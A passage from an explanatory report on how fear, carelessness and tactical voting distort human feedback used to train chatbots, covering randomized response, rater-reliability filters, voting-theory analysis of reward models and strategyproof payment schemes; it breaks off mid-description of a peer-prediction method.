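and the same holds with A and B exchanged. A small ε means strong privacy. With label flipping, the larger probability is p and the smaller is 1 − p, so ε is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). At p = 0.75 the ratio is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

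Seeing one label can at most triple the odds that the rater holds a particular view. If an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that a contractor prefers the answer criticising the government, a label for that answer raises the chance to 25%, and the contractor can still plausibly blame the software for the label.

The table shows how many labels a company needs to estimate the support for one answer as precisely as it could without flipping.

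| Labels flipped | ε | Labels needed if raters split 50–50 | Labels needed if raters split 70–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 1.2 times as many | 1.3 times as many |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 25% | 1.1 | 4 times | 4.6 times |
| 40% | 0.4 | 25 times | 30 times |

Flipping labels requires the fewest extra ratings where raters are closely divided, which is also where misreports do the most damage. At a 90–10 split, flipping a quarter of the labels would require more than nine times as many ratings for the same precision. A company could therefore flip labels only on sensitive subjects and leave those on code and arithmetic unchanged.

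Wu's experiments give some idea of how randomized response would affect a reward model, because Wu swapped labels at random, as randomized response does. Swapping 10% of the labels barely changed the reward model's accuracy, but higher rates halved the gap between its scores for good and bad answers. Wu used small models. Developers who know the flip rate can correct for it, but the correction restores the gap only on average and doesn't remove the noise.

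Mild flipping therefore seems tolerable, but it may not reassure a frightened rater. When software flips one label in ten, an observer who thought both answers equally likely beforehand and then sees the frank one recorded can be 90% sure that the rater chose it.

### What the flipped label leaves exposed

Label flipping hides which answer a person preferred, but not the conversation they were rating. A user who rates a reply about ending a pregnancy may worry much more about revealing the question than the rating. Randomization works poorly on the conversation itself, because randomly changing someone's description of their symptoms would make it useless. Flipping labels also can't recover the questions that users were too afraid to ask.

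Paid raters have less to worry about here, since they mostly judge other people's conversations, but they submit so many ratings that a pattern can emerge. If a contractor judges 20 pairs of political answers, chooses the frank one every time, and the software flips a quarter of the labels, the company will receive about 15 labels for frank answers. It would receive about five from a contractor who always chose the cautious answer. A result of 15 frank labels out of 20 is nearly 60,000 times more likely to come from the first contractor than from the second, so the pattern is clear even though each label remains deniable.

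The ε values of a rater's separate ratings add up, so 20 ratings at 1.1 each total 22, which is hardly any protection. The company could ask each person only one or two questions on a sensitive subject, or remove the link between a rater's labels before storing them. Removing the link requires the rater to trust the company, which randomized response was meant to make unnecessary.

### Understanding and trust

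A method can be mathematically private without making people feel safe. In experiments by Coutts and Jann (2011), which Bursztyn and colleagues summarise, at least 79% of respondents said they had fully understood randomized response, but fewer than 23% trusted it to keep them completely anonymous. Drawing attention to privacy can also make people wary. Bursztyn and colleagues cite John and colleagues (2018), who found that randomized response made questions seem more sensitive. A rater who had never thought of a comparison as risky might wonder why the company was taking such precautions.

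Software makes the procedure easier but harder to verify. A person who tosses a coin at home knows that the interviewer doesn't know the result. A contractor who clicks a button in the company's program has to trust that it reverses some choices and doesn't also send the originals. The company could help by publishing the code and having outsiders inspect it, but few contractors could check it themselves. Letting raters toss their own coins would solve that problem but bring back the mistakes that software prevents.

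Randomized response, like list experiments, can't hide an answer from the person giving it, as Bursztyn and colleagues note. A rater who doesn't want to be someone who prefers a cruel joke will click on the kinder one, whatever the software then does with the answer.

### Strategic raters keep their influence

A person who wants to steer a chatbot has no reason to become honest when the software flips labels. With p at 0.75, Warner's formula counts each label for A as 1.5 votes and each label for B as minus half a vote. Somebody who clicks A therefore adds, on average,

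0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 1 vote

Somebody who clicks B adds an average of 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × (−0.5) = 0 votes to A's total. Switching from B to A adds exactly one vote on average, the same as without flipping. The effect of a single false vote is random, but a campaign can rely on the average. A hundred people who falsely click A will usually add between about 83 and 117 votes.

Someone who tampers with the software can do even better. If they switch off the flipping and always send A, each of their labels counts as 1.5 votes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 raters are cheats who always favour A, and the rest are evenly split. If nobody's labels were flipped, A's recorded support would be 51.5%. When only the cheats bypass the flipping, the corrected estimate is 53% on average. The advantage grows as privacy gets stronger, and at p = 0.6 each tampered label counts as three votes.

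Randomly flipping labels to protect privacy also makes careless raters harder to catch. Suppose a company tests its contractors with 20 questions that have known answers. Without flipping, a perfect rater would get all 20 right and a random clicker about ten. If the software flips a quarter of the labels, the perfect rater's score drops to about 15, while the random clicker still gets about ten. With a pass mark of 13, about 10% of perfect raters would fail and 13% of random clickers would pass. The company could avoid this by leaving answers to the test questions unflipped, as long as the questions were not sensitive and contractors could not identify them. Stopping strategic rating takes a different approach, such as rules under which raters gain nothing by misreporting.

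### Measuring fear instead of removing it

A company could use randomized response to measure how much fear distorts its ratings without adding noise to all its training data. It would divide raters at random into two groups and show both the same sensitive comparisons. One group would rate as usual, while the company would tell the other that software was flipping a quarter of their labels. If the first group chose the frank answer 46% of the time and the second chose it 54% of the time, after correcting for the flips, the difference would suggest that fear had lowered the rate of frank answers by about eight percentage points.

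To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the company would need about 1,500 independent ratings from each group, a small number for a developer that already collects tens of thousands of comparisons. A null result would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that raters had nothing to fear or that they did not believe the software protected them. The company could ask raters afterwards whether they had trusted the software, and include a few comparisons with an obvious right answer to check whether the flipping had made them careless.

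## How can distortion be found in feedback already collected?

A company can find careless raters and some hostile ones in the feedback it already has, but it will usually miss people who give the same false answer every time. Most methods look for raters who contradict themselves or disagree with everyone else, and a frightened or calculating rater may do neither. To detect those motives, the company needs to run an experiment that changes what people believe will happen to their ratings.

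Researchers have tested these methods mostly on simulated raters and paid ones. When Meta filtered real users' ratings of BlenderBot 3, its reward model improved only slightly.

### Asking the same question twice

The simplest check is to show a rater some of the comparisons twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest. Even careful raters sometimes waver, so they too guess on a share δ of the pairs. The chance of getting the same answer twice is

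P(same answer) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats their answer 95% of the time. A rater who is careful on 80% of the pairs repeats it 86% of the time, and one who clicks at random repeats it 50% of the time.

A company could instead have an expert judge the same pairs, but this works badly where opinions differ. If 60% of raters and 60% of experts prefer A, a careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone clicking at random agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 ratings from each person.

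The model assumes that people misreport at random. Someone who deliberately picks the cautious answer both times will score 100%, higher than the careful rater's 95%.

Changing the question slightly exposes more kinds of carelessness. A person who always clicks the answer on the left looks consistent until the company swaps the positions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in a later session to find people with no settled view, and rewording them to find people whose view depends on the phrasing. Ordinary attention checks can't replace these tests, since raters who passed them still gave inconsistent scores. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the company meant "comforting" will pass all these tests. The company can find that kind of misunderstanding only by comparing how different groups rate the same item, or by asking raters what they thought the question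 meant.

Asking a rater the same question twice can expose a deliberate lie only if the reason for lying has changed in between. The company could ask once under the rater's name and once anonymously, but a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it. Having some raters answer under their names and others anonymously avoids this problem.

### Questions with known answers

Many companies mix "golden questions", to which they already know the answer, in among the ordinary ones. These catch people who click without reading, as long as the right answer is obvious and the question looks like the others. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) chooses as golden questions the pairs of responses on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model matched human labels on over 90% of the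 tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

They then tested 90 raters from the recruitment site Prolific, using either these disguised questions or pairs that contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every golden question right were more accurate on the rest of the task than raters who missed at least one. This gap was larger with the disguised questions, presumably because instructions are easy to spot. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, because raters can game a small set.

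However, raters have no reason to lie when a question is obvious. A contractor who is afraid to endorse criticism of the government can answer 50 grammar questions correctly and still choose the cautious answer on every political pair. Adding political golden questions might make matters worse. The reward model that selects them was trained on human ratings, and if those raters were afraid, it will score the cautious answer as correct with high confidence, so honest raters would fail the test.

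### Judging raters by one another

A company without known answers can estimate the answers and the raters' reliability together. It starts with the majority's choice on each pair, scores raters by how often they match it, and recounts the votes with more weight on the reliable raters. It repeats the scoring and recounting until the results stop changing. Dawid and Skene published a well-known version of the method in 1979, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to chatbot training. The method assumes that every comparison has one true preference.

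A reward model can also include reliability directly. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes giving each rater a number, β, for how closely their choices follow the scores. In the Bradley–Terry formula this becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (s(A) − s(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, a rater with a β of 1 picks A 73% of the time, one with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with a β of 0 chooses at random.

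Methods that weight raters by how often they agree with the majority can make a shared distortion worse. Suppose three of five raters always choose the cautious answer, while the other two honestly prefer the frank answer on six of ten pairs. The majority favours caution on all ten, so the three cautious raters score 100% for agreement and the two honest raters score 40%. The honest raters then lose influence in the next round.

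Filtering out bad raters disadvantages honest people with minority views, even when nobody is lying. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the bad raters through several kinds of checks. In one dataset, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were harmful. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, answered questions about their working lives.

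On the workers' survey, no filter classified people more accurately than trusting everybody, which is right for 81% of them. On the harm judgments, two filters helped slightly, but they worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. Removing more than about 5% tended to move the average rating away from that of the genuine raters, because the filters were removing people who honestly disagreed. Most spammers' ratings looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, and a filter based on agreement can give them high scores if that answer is popular. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, argues that companies often achieve high agreement by removing dissenters, and that the remaining views are typically Western, white and male.

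One remedy is to estimate a separate right answer for each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested this on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority that sometimes disagreed with the rest. The method's estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method that assumes a single right answer. It also recovered most of the minority's opinions, though less accurately than the majority's, mainly because it had so little data from the minority. With five ratings per item, about a third of the items would have none from the minority (0.8⁵).

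The company must know or guess which group each person belongs to, and people who fear surveillance may not want to disclose it. If a whole group gives the safe answer, the method will record that answer as the group's true opinion.

### An early attempt to catch trolls

In 2022, Meta researchers tried to identify bad feedback by comparing it with a model's predictions. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half were honest and half were trolls, and each user labelled about ten messages. The basic algorithm judges one label at a time:

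1. Split the labelled messages into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a classifier on the others, and use it to predict the labels in the part set aside. Do the same for every part.
3. Discard each label that differs from the prediction.
4. Train a classifier on the remaining labels and use it to clean the separate data that decides when training stops. Then train the final classifier.

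The user-level version discards all of a person's labels if the share that differs from the predictions exceeds a threshold. A combined version first removes the worst users, then the suspicious labels from everyone else. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, and the last row shows what that rate would be if the researchers could remove every bad label.

| Method | No trolls | Trolls flip 80% of labels | Trolls call everything unsafe | Trolls label at random | Trolls call only toxic messages safe |
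|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Trolls who call everything unsafe are the closest match here to nervous raters who reject every borderline answer. The combined method cut the error these trolls caused by more than half, because half of the users were honest and the classifier could compare the trolls' feedback with theirs.

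In the last column of the table, where the trolls submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe, every filter increased the error. Ju and colleagues suspect this happened partly because nobody in the data had labelled such messages correctly. A fear shared by nearly all raters would likewise leave the data with almost no honest answers to the questions it affected.

A gentler variant averages the trust in a label with the trust in the same user's other labels. Suppose the classifier gives a label a 40% chance of being right. If the user's other labels average 90%, an equal weighting gives 65%, and the company might keep the label. If they average 20%, the result is 30%, and the company would probably drop it. In a test on 527 messages that people had typed to BlenderBot 3, a variant of this kind found the bad messages more reliably than judging each message alone. The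 test did not cover users' ratings of the chatbot.

Companies can also look for unusual accounts, as the public voting sites do. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking how long people spend on each task and how often earlier clients accepted their work. These checks can reveal bots and contractors who rush, but not nervous people whose accounts look ordinary.

### Inferring reliability from two unequal models

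Golden questions and repeats do not suit ordinary users, because the company can't choose what they ask or make them rate the same answers twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a test that fits into the side-by-side choices ChatGPT already offers. One answer comes from a model that the company knows to be better, and the other from a weaker model. If μ is the share of comparisons that the better model would win among careful users, and η is a user's attentiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, then

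P(user picks the better model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

The company can then work out who is attentive without reading any of the answers:

1. Have experts judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ.
2. Make a first guess at the mix of attentive and casual users.
3. Use that guess and each user's past choices to calculate how likely the user is to be attentive.
4. Revise the guess to fit these results, and repeat step 3 until the figures settle.
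5. Keep the ratings of users who are probably attentive.

Suppose attentive users pick the better model 74% of the time (μ = 0.74), casual users pick it 50% of the time, and the company guesses that half its users are attentive and half are casual. A user who has picked the better model 33 times out of 50 then has an 86% chance of being attentive. If the user has picked it 30 of the 50 times, the chance is 21%.

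The company needs its own estimate of μ because the choices alone are ambiguous. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly careless (η = 0.2) with μ = 1.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 choices between two answers, with a reward model standing in for human judgment. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model either on all the choices or only on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Across four tests, the model trained on all the choices beat its original version 58–67% of the time, compared with 64–73% for the model trained on the filtered choices. Filtering raised the win rate by one to six percentage points, but it didn't help when the two answers came from equally good models, because attentive and careless users then make the same choices.

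The method can't be used to identify deliberate misreports, since η never falls below zero. Someone who always chose the worse answer would look careless and lose their influence, but a campaigner who rates honestly on everything except one political dispute would look attentive. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's short answers would wrongly seem careless, because the company's experts have set the standard.

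### Allowing for people who stay silent

Filtering cannot recover ratings that users never gave, so the usual remedy is to weight each rating they did give by the inverse of its chance of being given. If users rate 2% of ordinary conversations and 1% of sensitive ones, each ordinary rating stands for 50 conversations and each sensitive one for 100.

Weighting feedback to account for missing responses is unreliable when response rates are very low. Each heart that users gave Meta's assistant would stand for about 1,000 messages, so a few odd reactions could change the result. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same weakness in recommender data, where the method is right on average but can be far off in any one sample.

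Estimating who stays silent requires information about the people who did not respond. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had data on the field, publication record, career length and previous AI use of every scientist contacted. It used the data to calculate each person's chance of answering the survey, then weighted the answers to represent the whole group. This works only if non-respondents would have answered much like respondents with the same recorded characteristics. A chatbot company also has records of its silent users, but the records don't show who stayed silent out of fear.

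With signals such as copying an answer, the company also has to decide what silence means. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, estimate two things for every answer: the chance L that the user liked it and the chance T that the user would copy an answer they liked. If the user doesn't copy it, the chance that they liked it anyway is

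L × (1 − T) / (1 − L × T)

Suppose users like 80% of answers (L) and never copy an answer they dislike. In casual conversation, where people rarely copy anything, they might copy only 10% of the answers they like (T), so the chance that a user liked an uncopied answer is still 78%. For a factual question where T is 70%, that chance falls to 55%. Treating every uncopied answer as disliked, as Meta did with messages that got no heart, ignores this difference.

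Wang and colleagues report that the method trained accurate reward models, but they simulated the copying from existing ratings. They prove that the method removes the bias only if the estimated probabilities are correct, which is hard to check because different behaviour can produce the same copying rate. If users copy 8% of answers, they may like 80% of answers and copy a tenth of those, or like 10% and copy 80% of those.

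### An experiment on chatbot users

A chatbot company could test for fear and steering together by randomly dividing its users into four groups. It would tell half of them that it links ratings to their accounts, and the other half that it stores ratings without linking them. Within each half, it would tell some users that ratings shape future answers and the rest that it only counts the ratings. The music-player experiment varied users' beliefs in a similar way, but did not test whether they cared about being identified.

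The company would have to keep these promises. It would also have to explain that "future answers" means a later model's answers to everyone, since it can't personalise answers using ratings it hasn't linked to an account.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Linked and unlinked ratings, when the company only counts them | Fear of being identified, or a wish for approval |
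| Ratings that shape answers and ratings that don't, when neither is linked | Steering, or more careful rating because it matters |
| The effect of linking when ratings shape answers and when they don't | Being identifiable matters more, or less, when ratings have consequences |
| The share of users in each group who rate at all | Selective silence |

To distinguish users who are trying to steer the chatbot from those who are taking more care, the company could include Cai and Li's pairs of answers from a better and a worse model. More careful users should pick the better model's answer more often. Users who are trying to steer the chatbot might reward a style they want even when the answer is worse.

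Suppose 50% of ratings in one group favour the frank answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 52% in another group, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 9,800 independent ratings per group. It needs more if people rate repeatedly, because ratings from the same person tend to be similar. With five ratings per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, it needs 1.8 times as many, or about 17,600 per group. Testing whether the effect of linking changes by two points takes about 19,600 independent ratings in each of the four groups.

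If users rate 2% of their conversations, 9,800 ratings require 490,000 conversations. If a tenth of conversations are sensitive and users rate 1% of those, collecting 9,800 ratings of sensitive conversations requires 9.8 million conversations in total. A service with hundreds of millions of users could still collect that many quickly.

The messages may also change who rates. If unlinked ratings attract people who would otherwise have stayed silent, they could raise the share of positive ratings without anyone becoming more honest. The company should also compare the groups by the number of positive and negative ratings per thousand conversations, counting the conversations of users who never rated. A fifth group that sees no message would show whether mentioning accounts itself makes people nervous. As with the randomized-response experiment, finding no difference would mean little unless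 users had believed the message.

### What a filter throws away

Every filter removes some good feedback. In Ju and colleagues' first troll test, the combined method caught 83% of the bad examples, but 46% of the examples it discarded were good. When there were no trolls, filtering raised the error slightly. Cai and Li found that the best cut-off depended on how many users were careless, and that a filter that was too strict left too little data to train on.

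The loss matters most when users know something the model doesn't. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had AI models revise faulty answers with and without the user's comments. On complaints from 1,000 real conversations, a larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, while a smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. In a separate test on answers with planted errors, telling the model only that something was wrong raised the success rate by about three percentage points for the larger model and ten for the smaller one.

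Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI model to judge which revision was better. On the real complaints, the judge chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller one's. It seemed to give too much weight to style. A company that discards ratings whenever an AI judge disagrees with them could therefore lose the corrections that the model being trained needs.

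These results are about written comments, which contain far more information than a thumbs-down, and the researchers did not train a model on them. The figures for real conversations are also uncertain, because the researchers used another AI model to judge whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (an agreement score of 0.24 out of 1, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors). Fixing what a user complained about also doesn't prove that the complaint was honest.

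Giving suspicious ratings less weight is safer than deleting them, because the company can reverse the decision later. The company can also have people review a random sample of the ratings that a filter rejects. With a sample of 200, it could estimate the share of good ratings among the rejected ratings to within about seven percentage points. However, reviewers may not know enough about a user's question to recognise a correct complaint.

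## Can feedback be collected so that honesty pays?

In theory it can, with some loss of quality or extra expense. Researchers have designed ways of combining ratings that leave people who want to steer a chatbot little to gain by exaggerating. Paid raters care more about their earnings, so researchers have designed payment schemes in which an honest answer earns the most, as long as the other raters are honest too.

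No known study has tested these methods on people rating chatbot answers. The rules for combining ratings are supported by proofs and simulations. Researchers have tried some of the payments on people in surveys and games, with mixed results. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling people that honesty pays.

### Tactical voting in a reward model

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to many people's choices amounts to a Borda count, an 18th-century voting system in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that a reward model would rank answers exactly by their Borda scores if it had unlimited comparisons and could give each answer its own score. This is because the best-fitting scores predict the right number of wins for every answer, and an answer with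 more predicted wins must have a higher score.

The Borda count is easy to exploit. Suppose 100 raters compare a frank answer, a cautious answer and a joke, two at a time:

- 40 raters like the frank answer best and the joke least.
- 50 raters like the cautious answer best and the joke least.
- 10 raters like the joke best and the frank answer least.

The table shows how many comparisons each answer wins.

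| Answer | Everyone is honest | The 40 frank supporters vote tactically | The 50 cautious supporters do so too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 130 | 130 | 80 |
| Cautious | 150 | 110 | 110 |
| Joke | 20 | 60 | 110 |

If everyone is honest, the cautious answer wins, with a Bradley–Terry score about 0.34 higher than the frank answer's. If supporters of the frank answer choose the joke over the cautious answer, the frank answer leads by about 0.28, even though 60 of the 100 raters still choose the cautious answer over it. If supporters of the cautious answer then retaliate by choosing the joke over the frank answer, the joke ties for first place, although 90 raters like it least.

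Fleisig and colleagues point out that tactical voters on a public ranking site have to work out which models they are looking at. Someone who wants to promote frankness only has to read the answers. They can't predict the exact effect of each vote on a real reward model, but they can still use the simple tactic of voting against the main rival to frankness whenever it appears.

Some developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, the frank supporters' tactic would then fail, because the cautious answer still beats the frank one and ties with the joke. But tactical voting can succeed under the Copeland rule in other cases.

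The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives the example of a minority of low-income students who badly want information about Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. Ordinary preference training gives their wish too little weight, so people in their position have an understandable reason to exaggerate.

### How much damage one rater can do

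Some newer RLHF methods estimate each rater's preferences separately before combining them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two such methods are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting.

In one of their examples, the first rater cares only about one quality of an answer, say detail, and the second only about another, say warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 point in total and B 0.75, so the algorithm picks A and the first rater gets 0.5. But the first rater can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A then seems worthless to the first rater, so its apparent total drops to 0.5 and the algorithm picks B. The first rater now gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing.

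Raters can exaggerate in this way even if they only choose between two answers. Someone who picks the more detailed answer 99% of the time instead of 73% seems to care far more about detail, because the gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores rises from 1 to 4.6.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all the value the group could have had. The proof uses a quality that nobody cares about. Suppose there are ten raters, and answer A is worth 11 points to each of nine of them and nothing to the tenth. Answer B is worth one point to the tenth rater and nothing to the others, but it is full of emojis, which none of the ten cares about. If the tenth rater pretends to love emojis so much that B seems worth 100 points, the algorithm picks B, and the true total falls from 99 points to one.

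This requires an algorithm that lets one person's apparent enthusiasm outweigh the milder preferences of nine others. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the result for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that adds up the raters' estimated preferences. An ordinary reward model counts clicks instead, so a rater's influence depends mainly on how many clicks they supply.

### Why full protection is expensive

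Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof RLHF method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value, or a fortieth for a team of 40 contractors.

The proof relies on a theorem from the 1970s by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. If a vote can have three or more outcomes, the only rule that nobody can manipulate is one that always follows the same voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat each way of answering as a candidate in an election. Suppose there are 40 raters and the rule always follows rater 1, whose favourite answer has no value to the other 39. Those 39 would all love rater 1's second choice, and rater 1 likes it almost as much as the favourite. The rule still picks the favourite, for a total value of about 1 instead of about 40. Allowing rules to involve chance gives more options, but the same limit applies.

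Few real groups have such extreme preferences, so the typical loss would be much smaller. The theorem also doesn't apply when only two outcomes are possible. In a single majority vote between two answers, nobody gains by choosing the one they like less. Tactical voting becomes possible when a reward model combines many comparisons, because a vote on one pair then affects the scores of other answers.

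Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe how every strategyproof rule works. For each rater, the other people's reports determine a menu of possible results, and the rule picks the one the rater reports liking most. Lying can't change the menu, so it can't get the rater a better result and may get them a worse one.

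One such rule decides every choice between two answers by a separate vote, counting only which answer people prefer and not how much they claim to care. Another, called random dictatorship, picks one rater by lot and follows that person's preferences throughout. In the example with the joke, random dictatorship would choose the frank answer 40% of the time, the cautious answer 50% and the joke 10%. Nobody could improve their chances by lying, but the joke would sometimes win even though most people like it least. A company would not have to hold a lottery, since Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the rule's average effect on people's welfare.

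The researchers applied their framework to people's real preferences about chatbot answers, kidney allocation and other subjects to see who would gain and who would lose. Their analysis doesn't show whether people would report their preferences more honestly under such rules.

### Taking the median

Suppose a company asks three raters how cautious its chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 20, and they want 3, 5 and 10. If the company uses the mean, it sets the level at 6. The rater who wants 10 can claim to want 20, which raises the mean to about 9.3. If the company uses the median, the level is 5 whether this rater reports 10 or 20. This rater can move the median only by reporting a number below 5, which makes the chatbot even less cautious. Similarly, the rater who wants 3 can only move the median up, and the rater who wants 5 already has that level.

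Setting the chatbot to the median of the levels raters ask for gives them no reason to lie, as long as everyone likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. The drawback is that a large minority can end up with a setting far from the one they want. If 51 raters want level 3 and 49 want level 10, the chatbot is set to level 3.

A chatbot has many qualities, and the company has to infer what people want from noisy comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to this problem:

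1. Use each rater's comparisons to estimate how much that rater values each quality, such as detail or warmth.
2. Work out a range of plausible values around each estimate.
3. For each quality, take the median across the raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, this also gives a range.
4. For every possible way of answering, calculate the total value in the worst case within these ranges.
5. Choose the way of answering whose worst case is best.

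If the company knew the raters' reported values exactly, lying would never help. When the company estimates them from comparisons, lying can help a little, because a small error can make a quality that people slightly like look like one they dislike. The maximum gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each rater, so collecting four times as many comparisons halves it.

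The method also approaches the best possible result as both the number of raters and the number of comparisons grow. But the error from estimating preferences can grow in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. To keep that part of the guarantee unchanged, a company that doubles its raters needs four times as many comparisons from each. Contractors might supply enough, but most chatbot users rate far too rarely for a company to estimate their individual tastes.

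The method avoids the 1/k limit by making further assumptions, including that the company can adjust every quality of an answer independently. If frank answers are inevitably longer, this assumption fails, and a rater who wants frankness and doesn't care about length could gain by pretending to like long answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiment on raters.

### Charging people for their influence

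The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, from economics, makes exaggeration unprofitable by charging each person for the loss their influence causes everyone else.

Suppose three colleagues share a chatbot that can be either frank or cautious, and each pays for any loss their stated preference causes the others. Ana would pay $6 for a frank one, while Ben would pay $3 and Chris $2 for a cautious one. If all three are honest, frankness wins by $6 to $5. Without Ana, Ben and Chris would have had a cautious chatbot worth $5 to them, so she pays $5 and is still $1 better off. Claiming that frankness is worth $100 to her would change neither the result nor her payment. If Ben falsely claims that caution is worth $10 to him, caution wins. Ana and Chris then have a chatbot worth $2 to them instead of $6, so Ben pays $4 for something he values at $3.

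Most people can't put a price on a chatbot's frankness, but they can compare two answers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate people's values from pairwise choices, and calculates the payments from those estimates. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

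Landolt and colleagues designed their method for dividing up resources and tested it in a simulated electricity market, where households say which changes to their heating or laundry schedules they would prefer. Households already pay for electricity, so adjusting their bills is natural, but chatbot users would probably stop rating if a thumbs-down could cost them money. The method would also give wealthier users more influence, since they can afford to pay more.

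### Rewarding a good track record

A company can also reward honest raters with influence, by giving more weight to those who have been right before. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, propose this for services such as navigation apps. Workers report how likely it is that one of two answers is correct, for example about whether a road is congested. The app combines their reports to train its model, later finds out what the traffic was like, and updates each worker's weight:

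new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

α is a small positive number that controls how fast weights fall. The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0.

Suppose a worker thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion. Reporting 60% gives an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Reporting 100% gives 0.4, because the worker is completely wrong 40% of the time. If α is 0.2, the honest worker keeps an average of 95.2% of their weight in a round, and the exaggerator keeps 92%. After 50 similar rounds, the honest worker can expect to have about five and a half times as much weight as the exaggerator.

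Whether honesty pays depends on the exact formula. Hao and Duan give the example of a rule that assigns full weight to reports within 0.2 of the outcome (0 or 1), half weight to those within 0.5, and none to the rest. A worker who believes the probability is 60% would get an expected weight of 0.3 by saying so and 0.6 by claiming 80% or more. Hao and Duan also prove that workers can game common methods of judging them against one another by siding with the majority to gain weight. Under their own rule, honesty gives each worker the largest expected weight, and over time the combined report becomes nearly as accurate as the best worker's. They tested the rule by fine-tuning language models on existing datasets.

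The app eventually has to receive the right answer, in this case from sensors in the road. No comparable measurement can settle which of two condolence messages is kinder. For factual questions, though, a company would not have to check every answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) notes that this kind of scoring still rewards honesty even if each answer has only a small chance of being checked. A company could fact-check one answer in 20 and pay raters according to the results, as long as they couldn't predict which answers it would check.

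Hao and Duan also assume that workers want as much weight or pay as possible. A worker who cares about how the model behaves could answer honestly for months to build up influence, then use it to support a false answer on one political dispute.

### Paying for opinions that nobody can check

Peer prediction, like a bonus for agreement, pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's, but it tries to set the payments so that guessing the popular answer isn't profitable.

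Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a simple version for pairwise comparisons like those used in RLHF. It involves three raters and three answers:

1. The first rater compares A with B, the second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A.
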